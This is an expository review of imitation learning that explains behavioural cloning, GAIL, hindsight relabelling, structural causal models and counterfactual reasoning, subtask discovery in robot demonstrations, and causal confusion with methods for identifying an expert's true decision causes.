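# Learning causal models of expert demonstrators' high-level decisions for imitation

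## Imitation, high-level decisions and structural causal models

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the learner, acquires a skill from records of another agent exercising it. The other agent is called the expert, or demonstrator, and may be a person or a machine. Its demonstrations usually consist of the states it was in and the actions it took there. The learner uses them to work out a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each possible action) in every state. The field began by copying people. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that when no human expert is available, the expert is typically an algorithm, often a slow or narrowly specialised one, whose behaviour a compact neural network can reproduce.

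Much of what an expert does follows from a few high-level decisions. Each is a choice of subgoal, manoeuvre, route or treatment that governs many low-level actions. When a driver decides to overtake, for example, the next ten seconds of steering and pedal work carry out that decision. A learner can copy the low-level actions directly, or it can model how the expert arrived at the decision and leave the movements to a separate controller. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes systems that make this split, with one module predicting where to reach and another working out the sequence of actions to get there.

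A structural causal model describes how an expert makes high-level decisions, with explicit claims about what caused each choice. Unlike the usual imitation methods, such a model predicts what the expert would have chosen in situations the expert never faced, for instance which subgoal it would have picked on the way to a different destination.

### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, training a policy to predict the expert's actions from the recorded states. This requires no reward and no interaction with the environment during training. Once the policy acts on its own, its mistakes change the states it reaches next. If a cloned driving policy drifts slightly towards the kerb and reaches a position that no demonstration contains, its predictions become less accurate. These errors compound, and the classic analysis shows that the resulting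 shortfall in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps.

The worst case is much worse for motor commands than for a choice from a short list. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the shortfall grows only in proportion to the number of steps, not its square, under four conditions: training uses the logarithmic loss (minus the log of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action), the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, and one policy serves every step. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the shortfall does not grow with the number of steps at all. For continuous actions, such as forces and joint angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the controlled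 system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this as definitive evidence that no change to the learning procedure alone will help. That may be a little strong, since *Pitfalls* also reports preliminary evidence that more complex policies escape the problem, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with length when they cloned a trained expert on a simulated walker, which has continuous actions.

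Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's goal by looking for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of it. With the inferred reward, the learner can plan for conditions that the demonstrations never covered. Ho and Ermon (2016) note in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that compounding error is not an issue either, because the reward ranks whole trajectories and not single steps. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they repeatedly solve a reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop.

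Ho and Ermon then asked why anyone should recover a reward if the aim is only to act like the expert. They studied a policy's occupancy measure, which is roughly how often the agent takes each action in each state. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, provided nothing restricts or penalises the choice of reward. Their method, GAIL, aims to match the occupancy measure directly. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the two. Unlike behavioural cloning, GAIL requires the learner to act in the environment to produce its half of the data. The learned reward serves to match the expert's behaviour and, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*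 (2018) points out, might not be a true reward.

In many tasks, the goal changes from one episode to the next, such as where to put a box. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal g as an input alongside the state s. Cloning extends to this setting by adding g to the inputs. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robot manipulation, gives the usual reward, which is 1 if the next state is the goal and 0 otherwise. This reward makes reinforcement learning harder, because a learner that never reaches the goal gets no signal.

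Hindsight relabelling avoids this problem. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate it with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. Their algorithm therefore stores each episode twice, once with the goal the agent pursued and once with a goal it reached, and recalculates the reward. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. On a toy task of flipping a row of bits to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm succeeded with up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling succeeded with 50. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, their base algorithm solved none, and the relabelled version solved all three almost perfectly. Ding, Phielipp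 and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, combined relabelling with GAIL so that a few demonstrations could speed up learning further.

The learner can find out from relabelling where a sequence of actions leads, but not what the expert would have done with a different goal. A player who had aimed at the further net might have taken a different shot, and predicting that shot requires a model of how the player chooses.

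### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a collection of four things:

- the endogenous variables V, which the model explains;
- the exogenous variables U, which come from outside it;
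- a function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the variable's "parents", its direct causes within the model;
- a probability distribution over U.

The arrow in the equation means assignment. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so rearranging the terms would change the causal claim. All randomness in the system comes from U, and the values of U determine every other variable.

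*Improving Reward Estimation in Goal-Conditioned Imitation Learning with Counterfactual Data* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2023) models an expert's choice of subgoal as m = f(s, g, u), where m is the subgoal, s is the state, g is the goal and u is exogenous noise. The noise covers everything else that influenced the choice, such as habit or something the expert noticed but the sensors did not record.

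The graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so here s → m ← g. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an exogenous cause. Many SCMs have the same graph, because the graph omits the form of the functions. Its assumptions are in the missing arrows, since including an arrow from s to m only allows the choice to depend directly on the state, while omitting it rules that out.

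An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(x) means an intervention that sets X to the value x. Replacing the expert's policy with a learner's is also an intervention, because it replaces the equation that produced the actions.

Observing a variable's value and setting it can give opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic in which age, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects both treatment and recovery. The physician gives treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. With one choice of the example's free constant, patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover only if it is below 0.2. In the records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all 0.8 or older, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. But if everyone got treatment 0, 40% would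 recover, compared with 20% if everyone got treatment 1. Age is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and recovery, and leaving it out of the records makes the worse treatment look better.

### Which variables carry information about which

The graph also shows which variables should be independent in the data. To find them, we apply a rule called d-separation to each path between two variables, where a path may run along or against the arrows. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path passes through a non-collider in Z, or through a collider when neither the collider nor any of its effects is in Z. In the clinic, age sends arrows to both treatment and recovery, so comparing only patients of the same age blocks the path through age. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent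 given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.

The collider case differs from the others because looking at more variables creates an association that was absent before. Suppose that states and goals vary independently and the subgoal is m = g − s. Knowing s then doesn't help predict g. But among cases where m = 7, s = 2 implies g = 9. Selecting a dataset's cases by a common effect of two variables creates an association between them in the same way, even if neither influences the other.

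The same fact also helps us infer u. The noise u also points into m, so m is a collider between u and the expert's circumstances. Assuming u is independent of s and g, they carry no information about it until the choice m is known. We can then use s and g together with m to determine u.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Questions about a causal system come at three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y | x), or what an observed x suggests about y. The clinic's records are of this kind. Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), as when a driver wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in one recorded case if something had been different and the noise had stayed the same. An example is whether braking prevented an accident, given that the driver braked and no accident occurred.

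Behavioural cloning trains a learner on observations of an expert, but the learner must then act on its own. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) illustrates this gap with a simulated ant robot in a maze. Wind affects both a compass and the expert's turning, so a learner without a record of the wind mistakes the compass reading for the reason to turn. This is a case of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's choice but does not cause it.

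The difference between seeing and imagining shows up in everyday language. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, compares two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, someone else would have". We judge the first by reasoning from the fact that Kennedy died, and the second by imagining history without Oswald's shot, without assuming that Kennedy still dies.

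Pearl's procedure for counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction uses the evidence about the recorded case to infer its noise. Intervention, which Pearl calls "action", replaces the equation for the variable being changed. Prediction then runs the altered model with the inferred noise.

### One recorded choice, worked through

Take an expert moving along a straight line. Its position is s, its destination is g, and m is how far ahead it sets its next target. Suppose that the mechanism is

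m = (g − s) + u,

so that the expert aims to cover the whole remaining distance, give or take some noise with an average of zero. In one recorded case s = 2, g = 10 and m = 7. What would the expert have chosen had the goal been 5?

1. Abduction. The equation gives 7 = (10 − 2) + u, so u = −1. On this occasion the expert aimed one unit short.
2. Intervention. Set g to 5. The state stays at 2 and the noise at −1.
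3. Prediction. m = (5 − 2) − 1 = 2.

Without the recorded case, the answer would be 3, because the noise averages out and only g − s remains. That is the average choice of experts at position 2 with goal 5, whereas 2 is what this expert would have chosen on this occasion, when some unknown factor was making it aim short.

A model that predicts m from s and g alone can only give the 3. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) make the corresponding point about models of medical treatment, that a standard dynamics model does not take the noise as an input and so has no way to represent what the record reveals about the individual patient. Running many random simulations doesn't help, because each run draws fresh noise. In the toy example, the results would scatter around 3. An introductory post on the forum LessWrong,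 *What is a counterfactual?*, compares the counterfactual to replaying a game with something changed but the same die roll.

This calculation applies to a goal that changes at the current moment. If the goal had been 5 from the start, the expert might never have been at 2. We can also solve for u exactly in this example. If the decision were only left or right, many values of u would fit the same choice, so abduction would leave a distribution over them and the prediction would also be a distribution.

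The main difficulty is that nobody can go back and check the counterfactual answer of 2. Pearl makes the same point about patients, who cannot be tested both with and without the treatment. Giving many experts goal 5 could confirm the answer of 3, but the answer of 2 depends on the equation, particularly its assumption that whatever made the expert aim one unit short at goal 10 would have done the same at goal 5.

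### Why model the choice and not the motor command

Jabri and colleagues wrote an SCM for the subgoal rather than the motor commands because they expected the subgoal to be simpler to learn from a small number of demonstrations. They compare this to robot navigation, where one can learn the overall directions without learning the forces that the actuators apply. A robot arm may need several numbers at every time step, each depending on the one before, while a single subgoal covers a whole stretch of movement.

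Counterfactual questions also make more sense when they concern high-level decisions. We can ask what would have happened if a driver had taken the ring road, because the driver could have chosen to, and we can picture how the rest of the journey would follow. Asking what would have happened if the steering torque had been 4% higher at the ninth second is also a well-formed counterfactual question, but it is hard to see why anyone would want the answer, since no expert decides such a thing on its own.

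A model of subgoals leaves out how to move, so the learner still needs a policy that carries out each subgoal, and that policy faces all the difficulties of continuous control. If the expert's skill lay mostly in how it moved, the model misses most of that skill. Recordings also tend to contain positions and commands rather than decisions, so someone has to infer the subgoal from what the expert did next, and an error in that inference can look like noise in the expert's choice.

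The value of u can be inferred for a recorded case, but when the learner has to act, there is no recorded choice to infer it from. Jabri and colleagues substitute an average value, which in the toy example means acting on the 3. They also consider their counterfactual data lower in quality than real demonstrations, and warn that mixing the two could make the learner worse.

Someone who wants to build such a model and use it has roughly these jobs to do, in this order:

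1. Define the decision: say what counts as one choice, what the options were, and when the expert made it.
2. Find its causes, and separate them from things that merely tend to be present when the expert chooses.
3. Deal with hidden causes, meaning whatever the expert responded to and the recordings lack.
4. Fit the mechanism, under assumptions strong enough for the data to settle the counterfactual answers.
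5. Generate the choices that the expert would have made under other goals or in other circumstances.
6. Train the learner on the demonstrations together with what the model generated.
7. Check that any improvement comes from the causal model, and not from extra data or a larger network.

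## Defining the high-level decision and finding it in the recordings

A recording of someone operating a robot arm in a kitchen does not mark when the operator decided to open the microwave before moving the kettle. To fit a mechanism such as m = f(s, g, u), researchers have to identify both that decision and the state the operator was in when making it.

Occasionally the recording already includes the decision. A navigation system stores the destination, and a medical record lists the drug. This is the best case, because nobody has to infer the decision. But a stored goal tends to cover a whole episode ("prepare breakfast") and leaves out the choices within it.

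People can also watch the recordings and label them. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) describes 40,543 episodes in which human operators control a pair of robot arms. Annotators divided these into 533,913 subtasks, about 13 per episode, and described each in their own words. Such labels capture things that barely show in the motion, like which of two similar cups the operator wanted. They are expensive, though, and because the annotators were not the operators, each label is an interpretation of what the operator was trying to do.

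A rule or an algorithm can find decisions in the recordings with less effort. In *GHOST*, Krishna, Eisner and colleagues (2026) mark a subgoal wherever the robot's gripper opens or closes, and define it as the gripper's pose at that moment. One network predicts the next subgoal and another moves towards it. After training on human-operated demonstrations, the two networks together folded a baby's onesie in 80% of 30 trials, compared with 10% for a single network that went straight from images to movements. On the easier task of putting a plate on a table, the two networks succeeded 83% of the time and the single network 80%. Krishna and colleagues warn that the rule may not be valid for pouring or stirring, where the purpose can change while the grip stays the same.

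The remaining option is to treat the choice as a latent (unobserved) variable and infer it together with the behaviour it explains. Such a variable can represent choices that have no name, as well as uncertainty about which choice the expert made. The subgoal in Jabri and colleagues' model, which they call a "motivator", is latent. However, a variable that helps predict the actions might encode the operator's habits or the speed of the arm, and have little to do with any decision.

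### Three places for a subgoal in the graph

However we obtain the subgoal, a causal model needs to know where its arrows go. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, compare three possibilities for a hidden variable d that is tied to both the state s and the action a:

- **Confounder:** s ← c → a. The hidden variable causes both the state and the action.
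- **Intermediate step:** s → m → a. The state leads to a subgoal, and the subgoal leads to an action.
- **Selection variable:** s → z ← a. The state and the action together bring about z, and only cases that meet the criterion z enter the data.

In all three graphs, the state and action at time t also have arrows to the next state, and the hidden variable has an arrow to its own next value. None of the graphs has an arrow directly from the state s to the action a.

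Qiu and colleagues hold that subgoals are selection variables. Their example is a person at home who might go on a picnic or to the cinema. The picnic requires shopping, then driving to the park, and the cinema requires looking up the film, then getting tickets. These actions cause the person to end up at one place or the other, so different actions would have led to a different subgoal. The weather, by contrast, is a confounder because it affects the person's actions but isn't affected by them.

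They then give tests for distinguishing the graphs from data. Proposition 1 shows that dₜ is a selection variable if sₜ and aₜ are dependent given dₜ. This follows from d-separation, since conditioning on c or m blocks the path between state and action, while conditioning on the collider z opens it. Proposition 2 adds a second dependence, between dₜ and the next action aₜ₊₁ given dₜ₊₁. Together, the two dependences are necessary and sufficient for dₜ to be a selection variable.

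By Proposition 3, dₜ can be a selection variable only if it gives no further information about the next state once we know sₜ and aₜ. A confounder cₜ would fail this test because it influences cₜ₊₁, which influences the next state. Qiu and colleagues consider such an influence unrealistic for a subgoal, since switching to another subtask does not change how the environment responds to an action.

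The propositions assume that the data have every independence the graph implies (the Markov condition) and no others (faithfulness). They also assume that d has only one of the three roles, and the same one at every time step. An appendix relaxes the assumption of a single role. If hidden variables of several kinds are present, and state and action are still dependent given all of them, at least one must be a selection variable.

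Qiu and colleagues ran the tests on two datasets. One consists of generated colour sequences, in which each colour lasts for three steps or forms part of a ten-step pattern. The other has 100 trajectories of a simulated car following one of two routes that cross. In the colour data, the average p-values were 0.00 for both dependences and 0.99 for the independence. In the driving data, where each time step was tested separately, they were 0.00 and 10⁻⁷ for the dependences and 0.40 for the independence. Both sets of results match the selection graph.

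### A fourth graph that passes the same tests

The argument has a gap, because in most policies the state does influence the action directly. A driver who has decided to turn left still steers according to where the car is. If we add an arrow from s to a to the intermediate-step graph, d-separation gives the same three answers as for a selection variable:

| Variables tested | Confounder | Intermediate step | Selection variable | Intermediate step with s → a |
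|---|---|---|---|---|
| sₜ and aₜ, given dₜ | independent | independent | dependent | dependent |
| dₜ and aₜ₊₁, given dₜ₊₁ | independent | independent | dependent | dependent |
| sₜ₊₁ and dₜ, given sₜ and aₜ | dependent | independent | independent | independent |

In the colour data, for example, the generating program first picks a colour as the subgoal and then computes the action as the difference between the current state and that subgoal. So the subgoal causes the action, and no case is left out for failing to reach the subgoal, but the data still pass all three tests. The tests are good evidence against a confounder and against a subgoal that settles the action regardless of the state, but they can't show that the subgoal is an effect of the action.

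In earlier work from the same group, *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) do allow direct arrows, and they use a third variable to distinguish selection from direct causation. Suppose that X comes before Y in a sequence, and that W affects Y but is not otherwise linked to X. Conditioning on Y makes X and W dependent if X also affects Y, because Y is then a collider, but leaves them independent if only selection links X and Y. They prove that this identifies the selection structure without experiments or assumptions about the form of the equations.

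However, one of the proof's conditions on the graph is that two variables tied by selection must not be neighbours in the sequence. This is awkward for demonstrations because Qiu and colleagues are interested in the link between each state and the action taken in it, and those two are neighbours if we write a demonstration as state, action, state, action.

An experiment would be more convincing than any of these tests. We could put the same expert in the same state many times, vary the instruction, and see whether the actions change. They should change if the fourth graph is correct, because in that graph the instruction changes the subgoal before the expert acts.

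### Finding subtasks by matrix factorisation

Qiu and colleagues' method for extracting subtasks doesn't depend on settling that question. It looks for stretches of behaviour that recur across demonstrations, using a sequential form of non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that approximates a table of data as a combination of a few non-negative patterns. It works as follows:

1. Stack the state and action at each time step into one column, and put the columns side by side to form a data matrix X. Rescale all values to lie between 0 and 1.
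2. Choose a number of subtasks J and a maximum length L. Each subtask j has a pattern Oⱼ, a small matrix with L columns that describes how states and actions typically unfold during it. A second matrix H records when each pattern starts, ideally with a 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere.
3. Reconstruct the data by laying down a copy of each pattern wherever H says it starts. Row d of the reconstruction at time t is Σⱼ Σₗ Oⱼ(d, l) H(j, t − l), where l runs from 0 to L − 1.
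4. Adjust O and H to minimise the squared difference between the reconstruction and X, plus three penalties. The first pushes the entries of H towards 0 or 1. The second keeps the number of starts small, so that the method doesn't chop one subtask into many. The third discourages two patterns from explaining the same stretch of data.
5. Update H and O in turn by multiplying their entries by positive factors, which keeps them non-negative. Finish with one update without the penalties.
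6. Label each time step according to how much each pattern contributes to the reconstruction there.

On two versions of the three-step colour data, the method found the boundaries between subtasks with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false boundaries) of 0.99 on both. The best competing method, LOVE, scored 0.91 and 0.90. These scores are not fully comparable, because Qiu and colleagues built their own low-dimensional version of the data and copied LOVE's scores from the paper that introduced it. They also gave their algorithm the true number of subtasks. In the driving data, the method split each trajectory into three parts, at the two points where the routes cross.

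The harder test uses Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with demonstrations by people. Qiu and colleagues trained on two sequences of four subtasks (kettle, bottom burner, top burner, slide cabinet) and (microwave, bottom burner, top burner, hinge cabinet). The learner had to perform new combinations, such as the first sequence with the hinge cabinet at the end. They extended GAIL so that both the policy and the discriminator receive the subgoal as input. Over five training runs of about eight million steps, their method's average return was higher than that of three other hierarchical imitation methods on both new four-part tasks. The method also handled a five-part task. They report these returns only as curves.

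The Kitchen result supports the usefulness of the subtasks, but it provides little evidence about whether they are selection variables, because the rival methods also differ in how they segment the data and train the policy, and Qiu and colleagues report the independence tests only for the colour and driving data. In their trained learner, the subgoal comes after the state and before the action. The learner picks the subtask whose opening state is closest to the current state, feeds that subtask to the policy, and continues until it is near the subtask's final state.

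### What changing the goal would mean

The intermediate-step reading is more common in practice. Jabri and colleagues' m = f(s, g, u) follows it, as does Choghari and colleagues' policy, which predicts the next subtask from the camera images and the task instruction, then predicts the movements from the images and the subtask. Under this reading, changing the goal is an ordinary intervention on g, as in the worked example of the expert on a line, and the low-level policy carries out the new subgoal.

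In the selection graph, the subgoal z is an effect of the state and action, so setting it removes the arrows into z but doesn't change the behaviour. We can still select the records in which the expert reached a different subgoal and see which actions led there, but this answers only an observational question. Hindsight relabelling, which also treats the outcome as if it had been the goal, has the same limit.

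The difference is easy to see when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose that drivers in the records are equally likely to take a shortcut or the main road, and that drivers arrive on time half the time by the shortcut and always by the main road. Of the drivers who arrived on time, a third took the shortcut. A learner that copies these drivers will take the shortcut a third of the time, whereas an expert who cared only about arriving on time would never take it.

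Qiu and colleagues connect their selection variable to a view of reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. This approach adds a variable meaning "this action was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r(s, a)), where r is the reward, and conditions on it being true. In a deterministic environment, the most likely trajectory is then the one with the highest total reward. If outcomes are partly random, conditioning on success also favours trajectories that were merely lucky, as with the shortcut.

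"Changing the subgoal" can also mean changing the state variable that defines it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) defines a subgoal as a state variable taking a certain value, such as having one piece of wood in a crafting game. The agent learns to obtain the wood, and obtaining it counts as the intervention do(X = 1). The agent then explores to find out what having wood makes possible. This shows that the game requires wood and stone for a pickaxe, but not why a particular expert went for the stone first.

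### A plan before, an outcome after

I think the two readings are compatible if we use separate words for the two variables. Before acting, the expert forms a plan m, which depends on the state and the goal. The plan and the state determine the action. The outcome z comes later and depends on the state and what the expert did. The picnic example contains both, because before shopping the person already wants to go on a picnic, but they have gone on one only after reaching the park. Qiu and colleagues describe people as choosing actions according to the subgoals they want to achieve.

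A competent expert's plan and outcome nearly always agree, so the outcome is a good measurement of the plan. This is presumably why a rule as crude as "the gripper closed" works so well. The plan and outcome differ when the expert fails, changes their mind, or reaches something by accident. If an operator reaches for the kettle, knocks the microwave door open and gives up, labelling by outcome wrongly records a decision to open the microwave. A model of the expert's choices should therefore use the plan, m, and treat the outcome, z, as evidence about it.

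Real selection can still affect the data, because people often keep only the successful demonstrations. If an operator reaching for a distant cupboard succeeds only when they happen to aim long, distant goals will come with positive values of u in the demonstrations that are kept, even if u had nothing to do with the goal when the operator chose. Abduction in the one-line example relied on u being independent of s and g, and this assumption then fails in the data used to fit the model. Keeping the failed attempts, or at least recording how many there were, would help.

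### How current systems extract choices

Most systems built in 2026 don't use a causal model. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, now do much of the labelling in large robot datasets. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes subtask labels for about 1.88 million episodes. Its pipeline reuses existing labels where possible and otherwise generates them by giving a vision-language model about one frame per second.

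The quality of a segmentation depends on how the vision-language model is prompted. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) reports poor results from requesting the segmentation all at once, and better results from first requesting a list of subtasks and then locating them in the video. *Cortex* (2026) starts from an ordered list of subtasks and infers only the boundaries. *Critic in the Loop* (2026) argues that automatic labels of this sort are very prone to hallucination because the methods lack explicit constraints from physical space. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) partly addresses this by using the robot's recorded motion to select a time window for each boundary, and the vision-language model only to check when the subtask was complete.

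These pipelines also differ in what they count as one choice. The rules in *From Foundation to Application* (2026) treat grasping, carrying and releasing an object as a single subtask, and start a new one only when the object or type of action changes or the robot pauses for a while. Krishna and colleagues' gripper rule splits the same movement in two. A causal model of the longer segments would explain which object the expert chose to move, while a model of the shorter ones would also have to explain where the expert chose to grip it. Either may be useful, but the expert's alternatives are different in each, so the two models can be used to answer different counterfactual questions.

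The benefit of subtask labels for training also varies. Choghari and colleagues compared policies trained with and without them, both using a technique that keeps training on movements from degrading the pretrained network. Average success over six tasks was 28% with subtask training and 26% without. On a long task in which a person gave step-by-step guidance, success was 76% with subtask training and 16% without.

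Other methods use no labels. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) matches each video frame to one of a fixed number of skills, penalizing different skills for frames that are close in time. It then shortens each run of the same skill to one symbol and searches the resulting strings for repeated sequences, which become higher-level skills. The experts were a planning algorithm in Craftax, a two-dimensional crafting game, and a trained network in Minecraft.

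They measured how much the segments found overlapped with the true ones, where 100% is a perfect match. On a Craftax task with five skills in varying order, their method scored 59%, while two older methods scored 27% and 32% even though they were given the true order of the skills. On a simpler task with two skills, their method scored 63%, below the older methods' 75% and 76%. In Minecraft it again scored highest, but reached only 38%.

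Harvey and colleagues also note that in first-person view, walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone. Their method uses the surrounding frames to tell the two apart, so it infers the expert's target partly from what happened next. The "true" labels also come from outcomes, namely interaction logs and changes in the player's inventory.

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) splits 71 successful Kitchen demonstrations into skills, using demonstrations labelled only by which of three tasks they belong to. The algorithm first separates behaviour specific to one task from behaviour shared by several. It then looks for sudden jumps in the error of a network that reconstructs short stretches of the recording, assuming that a jump marks a change of skill. A classifier trained on the resulting segments recognised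 the end of a skill with 93.7% accuracy, allowing a margin of four time steps.

The skill-based policies predicted the expert's next movement with average errors of 6.9 and 7.8. These were lower than the errors of two other skill-discovery methods (10.6 and 12.9) but higher than that of plain behavioural cloning with a task label (2.1). The comparison covers only familiar tasks, where dividing behaviour into skills helps least.

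For each task, Zhu and colleagues find the most typical sequence of skills and force every demonstration of that task to follow it. This cleans up the segmentation, but it would be a mistake for anyone who wanted to model choices, because it erases any case in which an operator did things in a different order. If every microwave-and-kettle demonstration has the same sequence, the data can no longer be used to learn what made one operator start with the kettle.

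The timing of the boundaries matters just as much, because all these methods mark where behaviour changes, and a person may decide well before that. Suppose the operator decides on the kettle and starts reaching for it, and the algorithm places the boundary half a second later. The state recorded as the circumstances of the choice then includes a hand already moving towards the kettle. In a model fitted to such data, the hand's direction will predict the choice almost perfectly, and the model may wrongly represent the movement as a cause of the choice.

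## Finding what the expert's decision depends on

A hand already moving towards the kettle is one of many things in a recording that accompany a choice without causing it. Others are the previous action, the clutter on the worktop, and any light or gauge that reacts to what the expert does. To fit a mechanism such as m = f(s, g, u), we have to decide which of these belong in s. Suppose for now that the recordings contain everything the expert used, along with much that the expert ignored. (Causes that nobody recorded are a separate problem.)

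### How extra inputs can make a learner worse

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) gave the first full treatment of causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their example compares two driving policies with the same network design, trained on the same demonstrations. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the image with the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though braking is what turns on the light.

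Training favours the light because it predicts braking almost perfectly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes for a pedestrian during 50 of them. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two frames, which makes it 99.8% accurate. A rule that relies on spotting pedestrians would have to be very accurate to do better. But when the policy drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the driver's braking turns the light on in those too.

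To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks: MountainCar (a car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers added the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the policies given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower in the game.

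A driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, shows the same pattern without a planted cue. It compared two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent path. That policy predicted the held-out data better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half as much distance as the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

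### Searching over causal graphs

The obvious remedy is to use independence tests to find the causes in the data. Let Z be the previous state and action. A state variable that causes the current action should help predict it even when Z is known, while a variable that is only correlated with the action should not.

De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar. Taken alone, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant variable shared 0.654. Given Z, the three figures dropped to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so anyone relying on the test would conclude that nothing caused the action. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's current state, so once they are known, the current state adds no information about the expert's action. The causal graph doesn't imply this independence, so faithfulness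 is violated.

The test fails in the same way for goals. A goal that stays constant during an episode is already part of the previous state, so the test would wrongly find that the goal has no influence on the expert. That error would be especially serious for anyone modelling how a goal leads to a subgoal.

De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions. Their first step is to train one policy that covers every candidate graph. Each of n inputs either causes the action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ graphs, and a string G of n ones and zeros can represent any of them. For each training example, the algorithm draws a random G, sets the excluded inputs to zero, and gives the network both the masked inputs and G:

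π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever inputs it receives. Choosing a G afterwards selects a policy without any retraining.

The second step is to choose among the graphs. If the expert is available to answer questions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Let a mixture of the policies act in the environment, and collect the states it reaches.
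2. Pick the states where policies with different graphs disagree most.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Repeatedly draw a graph, score it by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers, and use linear regression to give each input a weight. As the weights improve, draw promising graphs more often.
5. Return the most probable graph, which keeps the inputs whose weights favour including them.

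In the driving example, a policy that uses the light and a policy that uses the pedestrian give different actions when someone is in the road and the light is off. The expert's answer in that state matches the action from the policy that uses the pedestrian.

The other version does not need an expert. It samples a graph, runs that graph's policy for a whole episode, records the total reward, and updates the weights with the same kind of regression. Both versions avoid trying all 2ⁿ graphs by treating each input's contribution as separate, so they could miss two inputs that are only useful together.

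The method also needs each input to describe one thing, which individual pixels don't do. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally describe separate aspects of the scene. To test how much this separation matters, they mixed MountainCar's variables together. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with 30 trial episodes, and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries.

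With trial episodes, the method performed nearly as well as policies without the misleading input on MountainCar and Hopper. It needed only tens of episodes and found the true causes in both tasks. It matched the corresponding policies in Pong and UpNDown, and improved on the confused policy in Enduro.

GAIL took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper, but the extra input made no significant difference to its performance. This makes sense, since GAIL evaluates the learner's own behaviour during training.

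The version with expert queries also found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. It used far fewer queries than DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert to label the states a learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. But querying the expert didn't work in the Atari games.

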